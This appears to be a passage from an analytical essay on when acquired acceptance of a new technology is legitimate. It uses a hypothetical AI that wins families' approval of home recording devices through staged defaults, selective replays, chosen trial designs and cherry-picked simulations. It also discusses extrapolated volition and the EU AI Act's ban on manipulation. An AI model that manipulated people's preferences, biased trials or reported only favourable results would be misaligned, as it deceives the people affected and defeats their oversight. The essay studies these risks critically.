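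Something similar could happen with shared memory. Suppose the assistant keeps unrecorded guests out of a street party, and the recorded families begin to see themselves as the honest ones. Their pride is a poor reason to approve of the device, but the AI has mistreated the guests, not the families. Aytac would revise Williams's principle to cover only domination, but the broader original seems better for judging the vote, because votes based on that pride would be weak evidence about the device.

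### Wants that adapt to what is available

In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983, reissued 2016) asks why a society should base its choices on what people want if those wants may have been shaped by a process that settled the choice in advance. The fox considers the grapes sour only because he is convinced he can't have them. His lack of interest therefore can't justify keeping them from him, although he would lose nothing if satisfying wants were all that mattered. Elster calls wants shaped this way *adaptive preferences*. If people's wants adapted to anything, every policy would satisfy them, and a vote would not help to choose between policies.

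The daughter is a good example, since she stopped wanting privacy when she saw no way to have it. Elster contrasts the fox, whose desires change without his noticing, with people who deliberately train their desires to fit the world, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Bovens (1992) argues that deliberate character planning leaves people with coherent preferences, whereas sour grapes does not. The daughter might call privacy childish but still save her secrets for walks with a friend. An investigator could notice that mismatch without knowing anything about the AI's schedule.

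Unnoticed adaptation can also be harmless. Someone who moves to a rainy country may stop wanting to eat outdoors and come to love long dinners inside without deciding to. La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster quotes, by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain. Elster's criterion also doesn't cover the mother's case, because she came to approve after a biased selection of recordings went well, not because she lacked an alternative.

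The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum had a related worry about people who adjust to hardship. Their *capability approach* judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes adaptation as a case in which people feel better off than their circumstances warrant, and treats sour grapes as one form of it. On this view, we should still be concerned about a contented family that can no longer talk without being recorded.

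However, to apply this criterion we have to know what people's circumstances warrant, such as how much privacy a decent life requires, so the criterion is not purely about process. That may be an advantage, since an AI could probably change how a family feels about privacy without changing whether the family has any privacy.

### Reaching for a value one does not yet hold

The philosopher Agnes Callard describes *aspiration*, the process by which people work towards values they don't yet fully hold. The concert-goer can't say what is good about jazz, so he lacks a jazz lover's reasons for listening. But he has a vague, partly second-hand sense that there is something worth hearing. Callard thinks this can be a genuine reason to keep listening, and calls it a *proleptic reason*.

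Her account is partly an answer to a puzzle about what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as becoming a parent. The change may look irrational by the person's old values and sensible by the new ones, and it is unclear which set should decide. Aspiration connects the two because the person is already trying to grasp the new values before holding them.

In history A, a volunteer might join as an aspirant, because she suspects that she and her husband remember their life together very differently, and that this matters. A neighbour might join only to get a free device, without any such aspiration, and may still come to value shared memory just as sincerely. Many people must have come to like coffee without aspiring to, so legitimate change can't always require aspiration.

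Aspiration doesn't guarantee legitimacy either. People who join a cult may be looking for something they only vaguely understand. An AI could also create the initial inkling, for example by playing a family one carefully chosen recording of a grandmother telling a story. The family might then do the rest themselves and sincerely feel that it had been their idea.

### Preferences about how preferences change

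Another approach is to let people set their own standards by respecting the preference-change preferences that Franklin and colleagues describe. This suits Finley's case, because a recommender that broadens Finley's tastes is much less troubling if Finley is happy with the change than if Finley dislikes being steered. Ashton and Franklin give the example that one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that kept him to his present tastes would be failing him too.

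Franklin and colleagues argue that we can't avoid relying on people's preferences about their own preferences by asking what they would want under ideal conditions. Those conditions usually include calm reflection, full information and freedom from pressure. But some people feel that their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments, so the choice of conditions already depends on preferences about preferences. Franklin and colleagues also warn that a weak preference about preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one.

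People's preferences about how their own preferences change can be objectionable. For example, a woman might have been raised to believe that a wife should take her opinions from her husband. If a library book convinces her otherwise, it has changed her mind in a way she didn't want, but few people would call the change illegitimate for that reason.

There is also the loophole that Ashton and Franklin noticed in asking for permission: an AI could change these preferences first. Suppose the daughter starts out with three attitudes:

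- She doesn't want shared memory.
- She doesn't want a household device to change her mind about such things.
- She thinks she should relax that rule only after talking to people she trusts.

If the AI might have changed the first attitude, we can use the second to judge whether the change was acceptable. If it might have changed the second too, we need the third. Ashton and Franklin allow any number of levels, so this can continue indefinitely. If the AI can influence every level, it can get people to approve of its proposal and of every way it won their approval.

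How much this matters in practice depends on how easily the higher levels change. Ashton and Franklin say nobody yet knows how easily a recommender could change them. They cite work suggesting that these preferences are more stable than everyday ones, though a chronic illness can alter them. In the five-day experiment on relationship advice described earlier, people became more accepting of sharing intimate information with a chatbot. Their standards may have shifted slightly along with their tastes, but this is far from showing that an AI could rewrite someone's standards at will.

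The same regress affects Christman's 2009 test, because the person imagined as reflecting has already been changed. Williams saw a version of it in judging a group's beliefs. Almost any belief passes if we judge it only by the group's current beliefs, but if we rely entirely on outside standards, asking how people acquired the belief adds little.

### Where the regress could stop

One possible stopping point is the standards people held before any contact with the AI. Someone could ask families which kinds of influence they would accept before the first default was switched on, and then hold the AI to those answers, which it could not have shaped.

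Other powerful parties could have shaped the standards people held before the AI arrived, though. A reader of Ammann's essays gave the examples of leaders who stir up nationalism and employers who teach people to value career success. Ammann agreed that nobody escapes the ideology around them, and that people can at best look for processes that sometimes let them move beyond it. Fixed standards would make that harder. A town that fixed its standards in 1950 might have forbidden any influence that led people to accept divorce. Children born after the AI arrived would also have no earlier standards to consult.

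A rule could instead allow standards to change as long as people approved each change by the standards they held just before it. This would avoid freezing anyone's views. But as with the murder pills, a long series of small, approved changes could produce standards that the person would originally have found appalling, because staged familiarization can work on standards just as it works on household devices.

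Kanwal and Tran mention requiring endorsement over a period of time instead of only at the end. If that period began before the AI influenced people, the AI would have to satisfy them both as they were and as they became. That would give their earlier selves a veto, which would bring back much of the problem with fixed standards.

Kanwal and Tran also propose a limit on inner conflict. They divide people's preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, and let D measure how far these layers recommend different actions. An AI's policy is acceptable only if

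D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … + γᵀD_T ≤ ε,

where T is the last step, γ is a number up to 1 that can give later conflict less weight, and ε is the amount of conflict allowed. One could hope that deeply held values would keep the other layers in place. If the AI got the father to ignore the device while he still valued discretion about his brother's debts, the conflict would count against it. But the AI could also reduce the conflict by making him care less about discretion. The sum does not record which layer gave way.

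A more promising stopping point is a set of facts about people's situation: whether they could easily leave, whether they could check what the AI told them against sources it didn't control, and whether some comparable families lived without the device. Even if an AI convinces the daughter that leaving is pointless, that doesn't take away her ability to leave. People's values can also change freely while these facts stay the same, so relying on these facts means holding much less fixed.

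This solution still depends on present values, since somebody has to decide which facts matter and how easy an exit must be. An exit also protects people less if nobody wants to use it. But people with very different views of shared memory could agree on such a list before the AI had influenced them, and outsiders could later check whether the facts still held.

### The harm of preventing change

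Freezing standards is a serious drawback because, as Ammann argues in a companion essay, blocking legitimate value change can itself wrong people. She imagines a society that systematically keeps people from pursuits that might change what they value. Even if it never alters anyone's values, it subjects people to arbitrary power and limits their ability to shape their own lives. Drawing on John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty, Ammann adds that people should protect their ability to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable.

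An AI could block change without forbidding anything. Ammann adapts the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's idea of *value collapse*. What people value guides what they notice, and turning a value into a number narrows their attention to what the number measures. Students who pursue a high grade average may pay less attention to wisdom or curiosity, and then fail to notice what they are missing. Numbers are still useful for comparing results and passing on information, but Ammann worries that AI will pursue numerical targets more effectively, and in more areas of life, than people do.

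In one of her examples, George asks an AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If the assistant chooses suggestions to fit his existing values, or to keep him predictable, he may never come across the hobby that would have taught him to value something new. He then has less chance to change his mind, even though no one has changed it for him.

Value collapse could happen even in history A. If the evaluators reported only how many quarrels the device settled, families might stop noticing that they had become less frank at dinner.

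Ammann considers the exploitation of people's changeable values the more imminent danger, and she hopes that AI might help people develop their values. Exploitation is also more worrying because people may not realise that they have lost anything if the AI has changed the standards by which they would judge a trial. A town that only misses a trial this year can hold one next year, provided that people still want to know the answer. This reason to worry more about exploitation doesn't apply if the AI blocks trials permanently.

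### The two histories compared

The table applies each criterion to the two histories. For history A, it focuses on the volunteers, because other voters mostly learned about the device from the published findings.

| Criterion | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Control over the change (Ammann) | Largely met, since volunteers chose to join and could leave | Partly met, since families could stop each step but could not see or redirect the plan |
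| No resistance on attending to the process (Christman, 1991) | Probably met | Probably failed if people consider the whole schedule, but perhaps met if they consider one step at a time |
| No alienation on learning the history (Christman, 2009) | Probably met | The mother may fail and the daughter may pass |
| Acceptance not produced by the power it justifies (Williams) | Met if the evaluators are independent | Failed on Rossi's broader version, but unclear if the power must be coercive |
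| Wants not shaped by a lack of options (Elster) | Largely met, since refusal stayed realistic | Failed by the daughter, but not by the mother |
| Contentment that circumstances warrant (Sen and Nussbaum) | Depends on how life with the device turns out | Depends on the same thing, and on whether families can still talk unrecorded |
| Working towards a value one partly grasps (Callard) | Met by some volunteers | Rarely met, since most families did not seek the change |
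| Change by causes the person accepts (Franklin and colleagues) | Probably met for most people | Probably failed by their original standards, but perhaps met by their later ones |

No criterion clearly favours history B, but several do not count against all of its 70%. Few fit the father's case, because a theory about how people acquire values offers little guidance on an objection that merely lapses. Ammann's criterion fits his case better than most, because someone who no longer notices a process is badly placed to stop it.

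### When the AI suggests an open trial

Suppose the AI openly proposes the public trial in history A, with all its safeguards, and the town agrees. The AI proposed it because it predicts that people will approve of the device once they have tried it.

Most of the criteria still favour this process. Volunteers control their own participation, the evaluators can contradict the AI, and people can still realistically refuse. Williams accepts that a belief isn't discredited just because somebody caused it, and it would be strange to reject a good trial because of who thought of it. The AI's preference for approval doesn't disqualify the trial either, just as politicians' hopes for approval didn't disqualify Stockholm's.

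A trial's result is less trustworthy if the AI also chose the trial's design. Suppose a three-month trial would end with 70% approval, because people quickly come to like using the recordings to find lost keys. A two-year trial would end with 45%, because quarrels over old recordings take time to build up. The AI predicts both results and recommends three months. Even if every volunteer is free and every published finding is true, the AI has decided the vote by choosing the trial's length. Checking only how each volunteer came to approve would not reveal this.

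The town could correct for it by choosing the trial's length itself, or by asking the AI which designs it had considered and what it expected from each. The suggestion would then be more like a colleague's proposal for an experiment. It would also help to know whether the AI would have suggested any trial if it had expected the town to reject the option. If not, the AI would bias which options the town tested, even if each trial was fair.

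Repeated trials raise a similar problem. Suppose the AI may propose another trial after every no, and each trial has an independent 30% chance of ending in a yes. The chance of getting a yes within five trials is then 83%, and every one of those trials could meet all the criteria in the table. The town would have to consider the earlier noes as well when judging the eventual yes.

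## How should acquired acceptance count when human values are extrapolated?

A town that had stopped trusting the AI's trials could ask it for a forecast instead. Before anyone installed a device, the AI would predict what people would think of shared memory if they understood it properly, and the town would act on the prediction. The AI would be estimating their *extrapolated volition*, which means what a person, or humanity, would want after learning more, thinking longer and growing in ways they wish to grow. The forecast would spare real families the AI's schedule of small steps. But the AI would still have to imagine families encountering the device, and those families may get used to it just as real ones do.

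### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) gave the idea its best-known form in proposing what an extremely powerful AI should do for humanity. Its first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is A, but his volition is B, because he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. For harder questions, the AI would model people's minds and estimate what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together". It would act where the resulting wishes agreed. Ideally, the estimate would match the opinions a person would hold if given new knowledge, a year to think, and fifty years of growing up.

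Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to describe such estimates:

- *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if they got one but would complain if they didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree, at medium distance they would first need a lot of education and argument, and at long distance they would find the result incomprehensible.

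Acclimatization can occur without producing muddle or spread. Suppose families who have lived with the device are glad to have it, and families who have lived without it are glad not to. There is no muddle, because each family is content with what it has. There is also no spread if the AI imagines only one sequence of events and that sequence predictably ends in approval. The verdict would look clear and settled even though a different sequence would have reversed it. The AI would find the spread only if it tried several sequences.

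Distance, meaning how far an extrapolated wish is from what a person would agree to now, is more useful. Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life people should act on a friend's volition only as far as the friend would readily agree, because we are bad at guessing what others want and too inclined to run their lives. He allows a powerful AI to go further, since different precautions apply to it. A family's approval after fifty imagined years with shared memory could be far from anything the family would agree to today.

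Yudkowsky wants to extrapolate people as they would develop among others, not alone in a padded cell, because some social influences make people kinder. The imagined families would therefore have neighbours, some of whom would own devices, so the influence that changed the daughter's mind about privacy would be included. But the extrapolation may also leave out social influences that aren't worth including, and Yudkowsky's example is the most appealing trash-talk television show. For the same reason, it could leave out defaults that make refusal look futile. He also wants people's volition to include only the desires they would want it to include. That gives a role to people's preferences about how their preferences change, but those preferences can change too, which brings back the regress.

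He also proposes that the AI accept a no more readily than a yes. Suppose our very distant future selves would probably value cheesecake very highly, for reasons we can't follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. By this rule, an imagined future family's love of shared memory would be weak grounds for installing it, while an imagined family's horror would be strong grounds for holding back. The rule offers less protection against an AI that is aiming for a no, because it could imagine the most upsetting sequence first.

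The rule is also not a fixed part of the proposal. Later in the same essay, Yudkowsky worries that it would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, because any large improvement would need too much agreement. He then treats the rule as a feature of a good place to live, which might belong in the starting procedure only if it didn't have this effect.

### Learning about it and getting used to it

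Suppose the AI imagines the mother living with the device for five years, and the imagined mother approves. She may approve because the replays settled arguments or because she no longer minds being recorded, and her final answer would be the same in both cases. An AI with a good enough model of her mind could tell which had happened, but someone would still have to decide which kind of change should count.

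Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the proposal, suggests that changes in people's values are valid when they come from, for instance, learning facts or weighing more arguments. It proposes extrapolating people in three directions: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and better understanding of themselves, perhaps with more self-control. It rejects simply predicting what a civilization would think in a thousand years, because the AI would influence the result and, even without the AI, people might by then have accidentally blissed themselves out while altering their own brains.

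Getting used to something isn't on that list. The AI would keep what the mother discovered about arguments and discard the father's failure to notice the light. But the two kinds of change are hard to separate when people can learn something only by living with it. Someone who has just moved to a foreign city doesn't yet know what it is like to live there, because much of what they feel is strangeness that will pass. The same is true of a family in its first week with the device. By the fifth year the family knows what life with the device is like, but it may have lost the sensitivity it needed to notice what was wrong. It may never have both that knowledge and that sensitivity at the same time.

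Whoever runs the simulation also has to pick the order and pace of the imagined experiences. To get approval, an AI could run the whole schedule of history B inside the simulation and report the result as what people would want on reflection. No real family would have gone through the small steps, so nobody could complain about the experience.

Looking closely at the simulation might not be easy either. Yudkowsky worries that a sufficiently detailed model of a person would itself be a person, so he prefers approximations, though he concedes that they might bias the results. A coarse model of the father could predict that he will accept the device by the third month without representing the light, and it would then contain no record of why he stopped objecting.

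### Advisers who have lived every life

Philosophers faced this problem earlier, in theories of what is good for a person. According to an *ideal adviser theory*, something is good for you if a fully informed and rational version of you would advise you to pursue it. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* compares these theories with Yudkowsky's proposal and notes that the theories have to be right in every case because they define what is good for someone, whereas an AI only has to estimate it well enough.

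Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that the approach is unworkable. He starts from the claims that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. For example, an adviser might have to live both with and without shared memory. After forty recorded years, the adviser may experience every disputed promise in the unrecorded life as a loss. After forty unrecorded years, the recording device may feel like surveillance. The order could change the adviser's verdict even though the two lives are the same.

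One possible solution is for the adviser to forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objected that suddenly remembering a life from a very different point of view may be nothing like living it, so the adviser could still misjudge it. He also thought the process might drive the adviser mad. And since a person's outlook changes over the years, each person would have many ideal advisers, one for each moment, and they might disagree.

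Connie Rosati raised a deeper doubt the following year, which Norlin (1995) set out in a review of her article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*. You can compare liquorice and peach ice cream without changing who you are, but you can't do the same with a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness, because to appreciate either fully you must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both lives would be so changeable that they would have no independent personality left from which to prefer one. For shared memory, the adviser would have to value privacy as the daughter once did and also find it childish, as she does now.

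Norlin doubted that Rosati had shown such an adviser to be impossible. He also noted that her arguments apply to advisers who know everything about their options, not to advisers who know only as much as the person is capable of knowing. A town would lose very little by settling for the less informed adviser, since it needs to decide sensibly about one device, not rank all possible lives perfectly.

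In *Against utilitarianism*, an outline of Sobel's argument and the replies to it, the writer Gwern similarly argues that Sobel's objections are fatal only if the adviser must never err, and that an adviser who sometimes contradicts itself can still be useful. One reader adds that some comparisons are easy, such as that a day reading a good book is better than a day being beaten up by angry baboons. Order is not a concern in such cases. Another reader suggests that if equally well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, those lives may be incomparable. Order probably matters most where the options are close or people have no settled view, and both may be true of shared memory.

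One remedy is to replace the single adviser with a parliament. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* describes simulating many versions of a person, from different starting times and along different paths, and letting some of them vote and trade. Some of the mother's delegates would have had the device since childhood, some would have got it late, and others never, so no single order of events would decide the outcome. But someone still has to choose the delegates, and if nine out of ten had lived through history B, the parliament would reach the same result as history B. A reader of the article also worried that delegates might argue for whichever life would make the original person more like themselves, in which case those who had got used to recording would recommend getting used to it.

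In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky proposed that the AI instead model how his *current* values judge possible future experiences, including what he now thinks about acquiring new desires and having them fulfilled. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin an excellent idea, but he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him heroin. His proposal would stop an AI from winning approval by imagining people who had already changed. Yudkowsky admits that it mostly moves the difficulty to another part of the design. It also favors present values, which brings some danger of locking them in.

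Heroin is easier to judge than shared memory because we know a good deal about heroin's effects without asking addicts what they think of it. Much of the evidence about shared memory would be the opinions of people who have lived with it.

### When idealizations disagree

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that full information may not be enough to pick out one ideal version of a person. He imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without any false statements or logical errors. Should your ideal self have read it? You might call its effect brainwashing before reading it, but you would call it insight afterwards. Even if every version of you eventually has the same experiences, the order could lead them to different values.

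Asking the ideal self which idealization is correct restarts the regress, since the new egoist will probably approve of having read the novel. Carlsmith concludes that no hypothetical version of a person has authority over what that person should value unless the person grants it. He also allows that different idealizations may agree about much. On this view, the AI's forecast could inform the town's decision about shared memory, but the town would have to decide which imagined people to listen to.

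The philosopher David Enoch, quoted in *Against utilitarianism*, argues that it makes sense to check a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong. Similarly, an order of experiences can mislead the imagined family only if there is something for the family to be right about. Whether the device causes more quarrels than it settles is a matter of fact, so an order that hides the quarrels gives the family a false picture. But whether a frank life is better than a well-documented one may have no answer independent of what people come to care about. In that case, we can't dismiss the verdict people reach after one order as an error simply because they would reach a different one after another.

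In 2014, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong pointed out another danger. If an AI searches possible futures for the ones that look best to people, some will look wonderful without being so. Armstrong called a future designed to attract us while hiding something terrible a *siren world*. A search can also find a deceptively attractive future that no one designed. The wider the search, the more likely it is that the top-ranked future came first because of features that impress the judges. Armstrong therefore preferred limited searches that settle for a good outcome.

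The same applies if an AI searches imagined histories for the one after which simulated people approve most strongly. Like a system trained on approval ratings, it could arrive at history B without intending to deceive.

### Trying to break the acceptance

If no ideal version of a person is authoritative, one can at least test how easily their acceptance changes. The AI could vary the conditions under which people came to accept shared memory, or those under which they now judge it, and see whether they still approve. Simulated people make this easier because the AI can restart the same person from the beginning.

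The simplest change is to reorder the recordings. The mother might see the ones that made quarrels worse before the ones that settled them. If she approves either way, her approval doesn't depend on the order the assistant chose.

Removing the default would show how much of the approval depends on nobody having to act. Every device would switch off on a fixed date, and families would have to say whether they wanted it back. If 70% had said they approved but only 25% asked for it back, many of the 70% probably had no strong wish to keep it. A few might approve of other people's devices without wanting their own. This test would still not remove the default's past influence, since a family may ask for the device back because years of having it on made it seem normal.

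Removing the option for a while might bring back objections that had faded. Stockholm did something like this when it stopped charging drivers seven weeks before its referendum. If the device disappeared for three months and then came back, the father might notice its light again, and the daughter would have had some conversations that nobody could replay. Missing the device in the first week would be weak evidence in its favour, because families might miss it only because they had stopped writing down appointments, and people also miss harmful things, such as heroin. It would be better evidence if they still wanted the device after rebuilding their old habits. But people also get used to living without things, so a family that no longer wants the device after two years may have acclimatized to its absence.

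Full disclosure would mean telling people the schedule, the reason for each default and how the assistant chose its replays. As with disclosed defaults, telling people may change little on its own, so the mother would also need to see the recordings she missed, such as those that would have made quarrels worse. Disclosure is a weaker test for the daughter because her standards may have changed too.

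People who never had the device could review the whole case, and they would notice that nobody at dinner mentions money any more, which the family may have stopped noticing. But unfamiliarity distorts judgment too. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing America in 2000. Many abolitionists would be glad that slavery had ended but disgusted by marriages between black and white people, and some might wonder whether abolition had been a good idea. He is certain that a good future would contain something that horrifies us.

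This is a problem for one of his own possible safeguards, a *Last Judge* who would look at the extrapolated future and approve it or stop the AI. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks in this role, who would be appalled by a future without glorious deaths in combat. It also warns that the simulated future might contain things that could hack the mind of anyone who looked at it. Unexposed reviewers may therefore be better at finding what has changed than at deciding whether the change was bad. They could put each objection to the family, who might answer it by saying "yes, we stopped talking about money, and we're happier," or might be surprised by it and learn something.

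Carlsmith discusses another check, which is whether the same process would have worked whatever its content. Suppose the AI used the same small steps and defaults to promote the opposite proposal, a ban on all recording at home, and 70% came to approve of that too. We would then learn a lot from the approval about how the steps influence people, but almost nothing about whether recording at home is a good idea.

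### The reversal test

In 2006 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a test for status quo bias in debates about changing human abilities, which also involves considering a change in the opposite direction. If someone thinks it would be bad to increase some quantity and also bad to reduce it, they owe an explanation of why the present amount happens to be about right. Without one, we should suspect that they favour it because it is the present amount.

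For shared memory, the quantity could be how much of family life people can replay. Before the device, most families have some photographs and a few videos. People who reject whole-day recording could say whether they would rather have no photographs or videos. If they reject that too, they may still have a good explanation for preferring the current amount. Perhaps people know when someone is filming a birthday, so the camera doesn't catch them off guard. Bostrom and Ord also accept explanations based on the costs or risks of a change. But if the 85% who at first opposed shared memory had no such explanation, their opposition would look more like attachment to what they already had.

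After five years of history B, whole-day recording is the status quo, so an AI applying the full test would put the same question to the people who approve of it as to the original opponents. It would ask whether they would like the device to also record what they mutter to themselves, or to go back to recording only birthdays. If they reject both changes and can't say why whole days are about right, their acceptance deserves the same suspicion as the original opposition.

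Bostrom and Ord added a second version, the *double reversal test*. To apply it here, we would ask people to imagine that an illness weakens everyone's memory for conversations, and that families adopt the device to make up for it. We would then ask whether the families should give up the device when the illness disappears years later. Someone who opposes shared memory today but would keep the device in that case seems to object to the change more than to the result. But the imagined families have had years to get used to the device, so the wish to keep it may reflect the same bias, this time in favour of the device. The test can show that people's answers depend on what is already in place, but not how much recording is best.

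### Two orders, 70% and 40%

Suppose 1,000 volunteers try shared memory for two years, and chance decides the order in which each of them meets it. By the end, everyone has had the same four experiences, with nothing switched on by default. Half follow the gentle order: birthdays, the log of promises, whole days, and finally a month of replaying old arguments. The others follow the abrupt order, which starts with whole days and old arguments and ends with the log and birthdays. Afterwards, 70% of the gentle group and 40% of the abrupt group approve. (These figures are invented, like the earlier ones.)

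With 500 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.7 × 0.3/500 + 0.4 × 0.6/500), or 3 percentage points. The 30-point gap is ten times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The order changed what some people approve of. The gentle group had the unpleasant month last, so a pleasant ending doesn't explain its higher approval.

The two percentages also limit how many people could have been affected. If *a* is the share who would approve after either order, then 70% − *a* would approve only after the gentle one, 40% − *a* only after the abrupt one, and *a* − 10% after neither. No share can be negative, so *a* lies between 10% and 40%.

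| What people would say | Smallest possible share | Largest possible share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes after either order | 10% | 40% |
| Yes only after the gentle order | 30% | 60% |
| Yes only after the abrupt order | 0% | 30% |
| No after either order | 0% | 30% |

Somewhere between 30% and 90% of people would therefore give an answer that depends on the order. The trial can't narrow this range, because nobody can live through both orders as a beginner. A simulation could, by taking an accurate model of each volunteer through one order, then restarting it with no memory of the first and taking it through the other. This avoids Sobel's problem with recovered memories, because the AI only counts the answers and nobody has to combine the two lives.

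The results don't show that either figure is the true level of support. The average, 55%, isn't the true level either, because it depends on choosing these two orders and weighting them equally. A third order might produce 25% or 80%. The results also don't show that anyone manipulated the 70%, since chance assigned the order and the organisers had no stake in the answer.

We also can't conclude that the whole gap comes from habituation. A perfect reasoner would reach the same beliefs if the same evidence arrived in a different order, because the probability of a claim given both *E* and *F* doesn't depend on which came first. People forget things and stop paying attention, so their beliefs can depend on the order even when the evidence is the same. But the order may also change the evidence. A family that starts with whole days might have a bad quarrel in the first month and speak guardedly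 from then on, so all its later recordings would be different. The organisers could ask both groups how many quarrels they expect the device to cause. If the groups agree about that and about the device's other effects, but their approval still differs by 30 points, different beliefs about its effects can't explain the gap.

They could also ask again after a year. If approval had moved to 57% and 53%, most of the effect of order would have been temporary. If it had stayed at 70% and 40%, the two groups would have settled into different views.

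The result matters most when someone wants to turn approval into a decision. A majority approves after the gentle order but not after the abrupt one, so an AI could claim majority support only because of the order it chose. Yudkowsky would count this as spread and leave the option open. Arbital discusses a similar difficulty with someone whose preferences about pizza toppings are circular. One could explain the circle to them and then ask what they want, but if their answer varies wildly with the explanation, it is better to fall back on a simpler method, such as letting them choose their own toppings. For shared memory, that might mean letting each household decide, although this doesn't settle what to do about guests or families whose members disagree. If the two orders had given 70% and 60%, a majority would have approved after both, and the choice of order would have mattered much less.

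Choosing among more orders makes the problem worse. Four experiences can come in 24 orders, but half are ruled out because they put the old arguments before the whole-day recordings that capture them. Suppose approval varies independently across the remaining 12 orders along a bell curve, with an average of 55% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An AI that simulated all 12 and reported only the highest approval would report about 71% on average.

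Yudkowsky had a related worry about programmers who keep redefining humanity's volition until they like the result. He would allow them about three tries, which he equates to 1.6 bits of influence over the future, and thinks they should be extremely reluctant to look through sixteen results. By the same measure, choosing freely among 12 orders would give the AI about 3.6 bits. If it has to report every order it tried, the town can at least see the other eleven results.

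### Whether a path-dependent value counts for less

An obvious objection to all these tests is that human values normally depend on what happened to people, and in what order. A woman who became a nurse after caring for her father, for example, might have become an engineer if he had stayed well. Carlsmith makes this point against the check on whether a process works whatever its content, since growing up somewhere can attach people to almost any town and we don't think less of their attachment for that. If a value had to survive every possible order of experiences, people might have to give up most of what they love.

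Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead humanity to different stable outcomes, and that even a bird chirping outside the programmers' window could determine which one they reach. He doesn't mind which outcome it is, as long as it is a good place to live.

I think the reply succeeds for values that people already hold.

The nurse doesn't have to show that she would have chosen nursing in every possible life. Similarly, a family that has come to love its recordings doesn't have to show that it would have loved them after the abrupt order. Taking the recordings away would hurt the family, however the attachment arose.

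An imagined family hasn't yet built a life around the device, so it would lose nothing if the town rejected the device. The AI is using an attachment that people would form as a reason to create the conditions for it. If they would become equally attached to life without the device, the two predicted attachments cancel out. Acquired acceptance should therefore usually count for more once people have it than when an AI only predicts it. This gives an AI a reason to install the device before asking people, so how a real attachment arose still matters when judging the AI, even if that history doesn't cancel the family's claim to keep its recordings.

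It also matters what people use the value for. Someone's love of their home town is a good reason for them to stay, but a poor reason to move strangers there on the grounds that they would grow to love it too. A vote on shared memory affects the guests and neighbours of those who approve, as well as the families who would still say no. These people can reasonably ask for support that doesn't depend on one favourable sequence.

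Discounting acquired acceptance too heavily could also discard changes worth keeping. Some of the Americans who came to accept marriages between black and white people may have done so partly by living near such couples. An extrapolation that threw out everything people had got used to might have thrown out that acceptance. But it probably didn't depend on one careful sequence, since people could have reached it by meeting the couples, hearing the arguments, or finding that the predicted disasters never came. Approval of shared memory would deserve similar weight if people reached it after sharing memories in many different orders, including ones that began with the quarrels. If they reached it only when birthdays came first, the town would have a reason to let curious families try the device, but not to install it in every home.

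## Which rules and designs could prevent manufactured acceptance?

If a town lets curious families try the device, it also needs a way to stop the AI from gradually making everyone else curious. It could start with the law, since the European Union already bans some manipulation by AI.

### What European law prohibits

The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act. The original proposal targeted subliminal techniques, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes how later amendments added manipulative and deceptive ones. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which appeared in February 2025, divide the ban into four conditions. A system is illegal only if it meets all of them:

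1. Someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. The result causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

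History B meets the first condition because a company sells the assistant. The Act exempts people who use AI at home for purely personal purposes, but not the company that supplies it.

The second condition probably holds too. The guidelines describe subliminal techniques as influencing people who are unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values and opinions. Families in history B can see each device but don't know why the steps come in that order. The guidelines also say that a technique people know about can still be manipulative if they can't resist it, which might cover an AI that announces its whole plan. No human has to intend the manipulation. One of the guidelines' examples is a system that learns manipulative techniques because they raise its ratings from human feedback. But if the manipulation is incidental, a company that has taken suitable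 precautions may escape the ban.

The third condition is harder to prove. Under the guidelines, an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI might affect one's own behaviour. No family in history B knew the last of these. But minor influences don't count, and the AI keeps each step small. A regulator would therefore have to treat the whole series as one technique, which seems possible because the guidelines allow for compound effects. The regulator would then have to show that the series was likely to impair an average person's decision.

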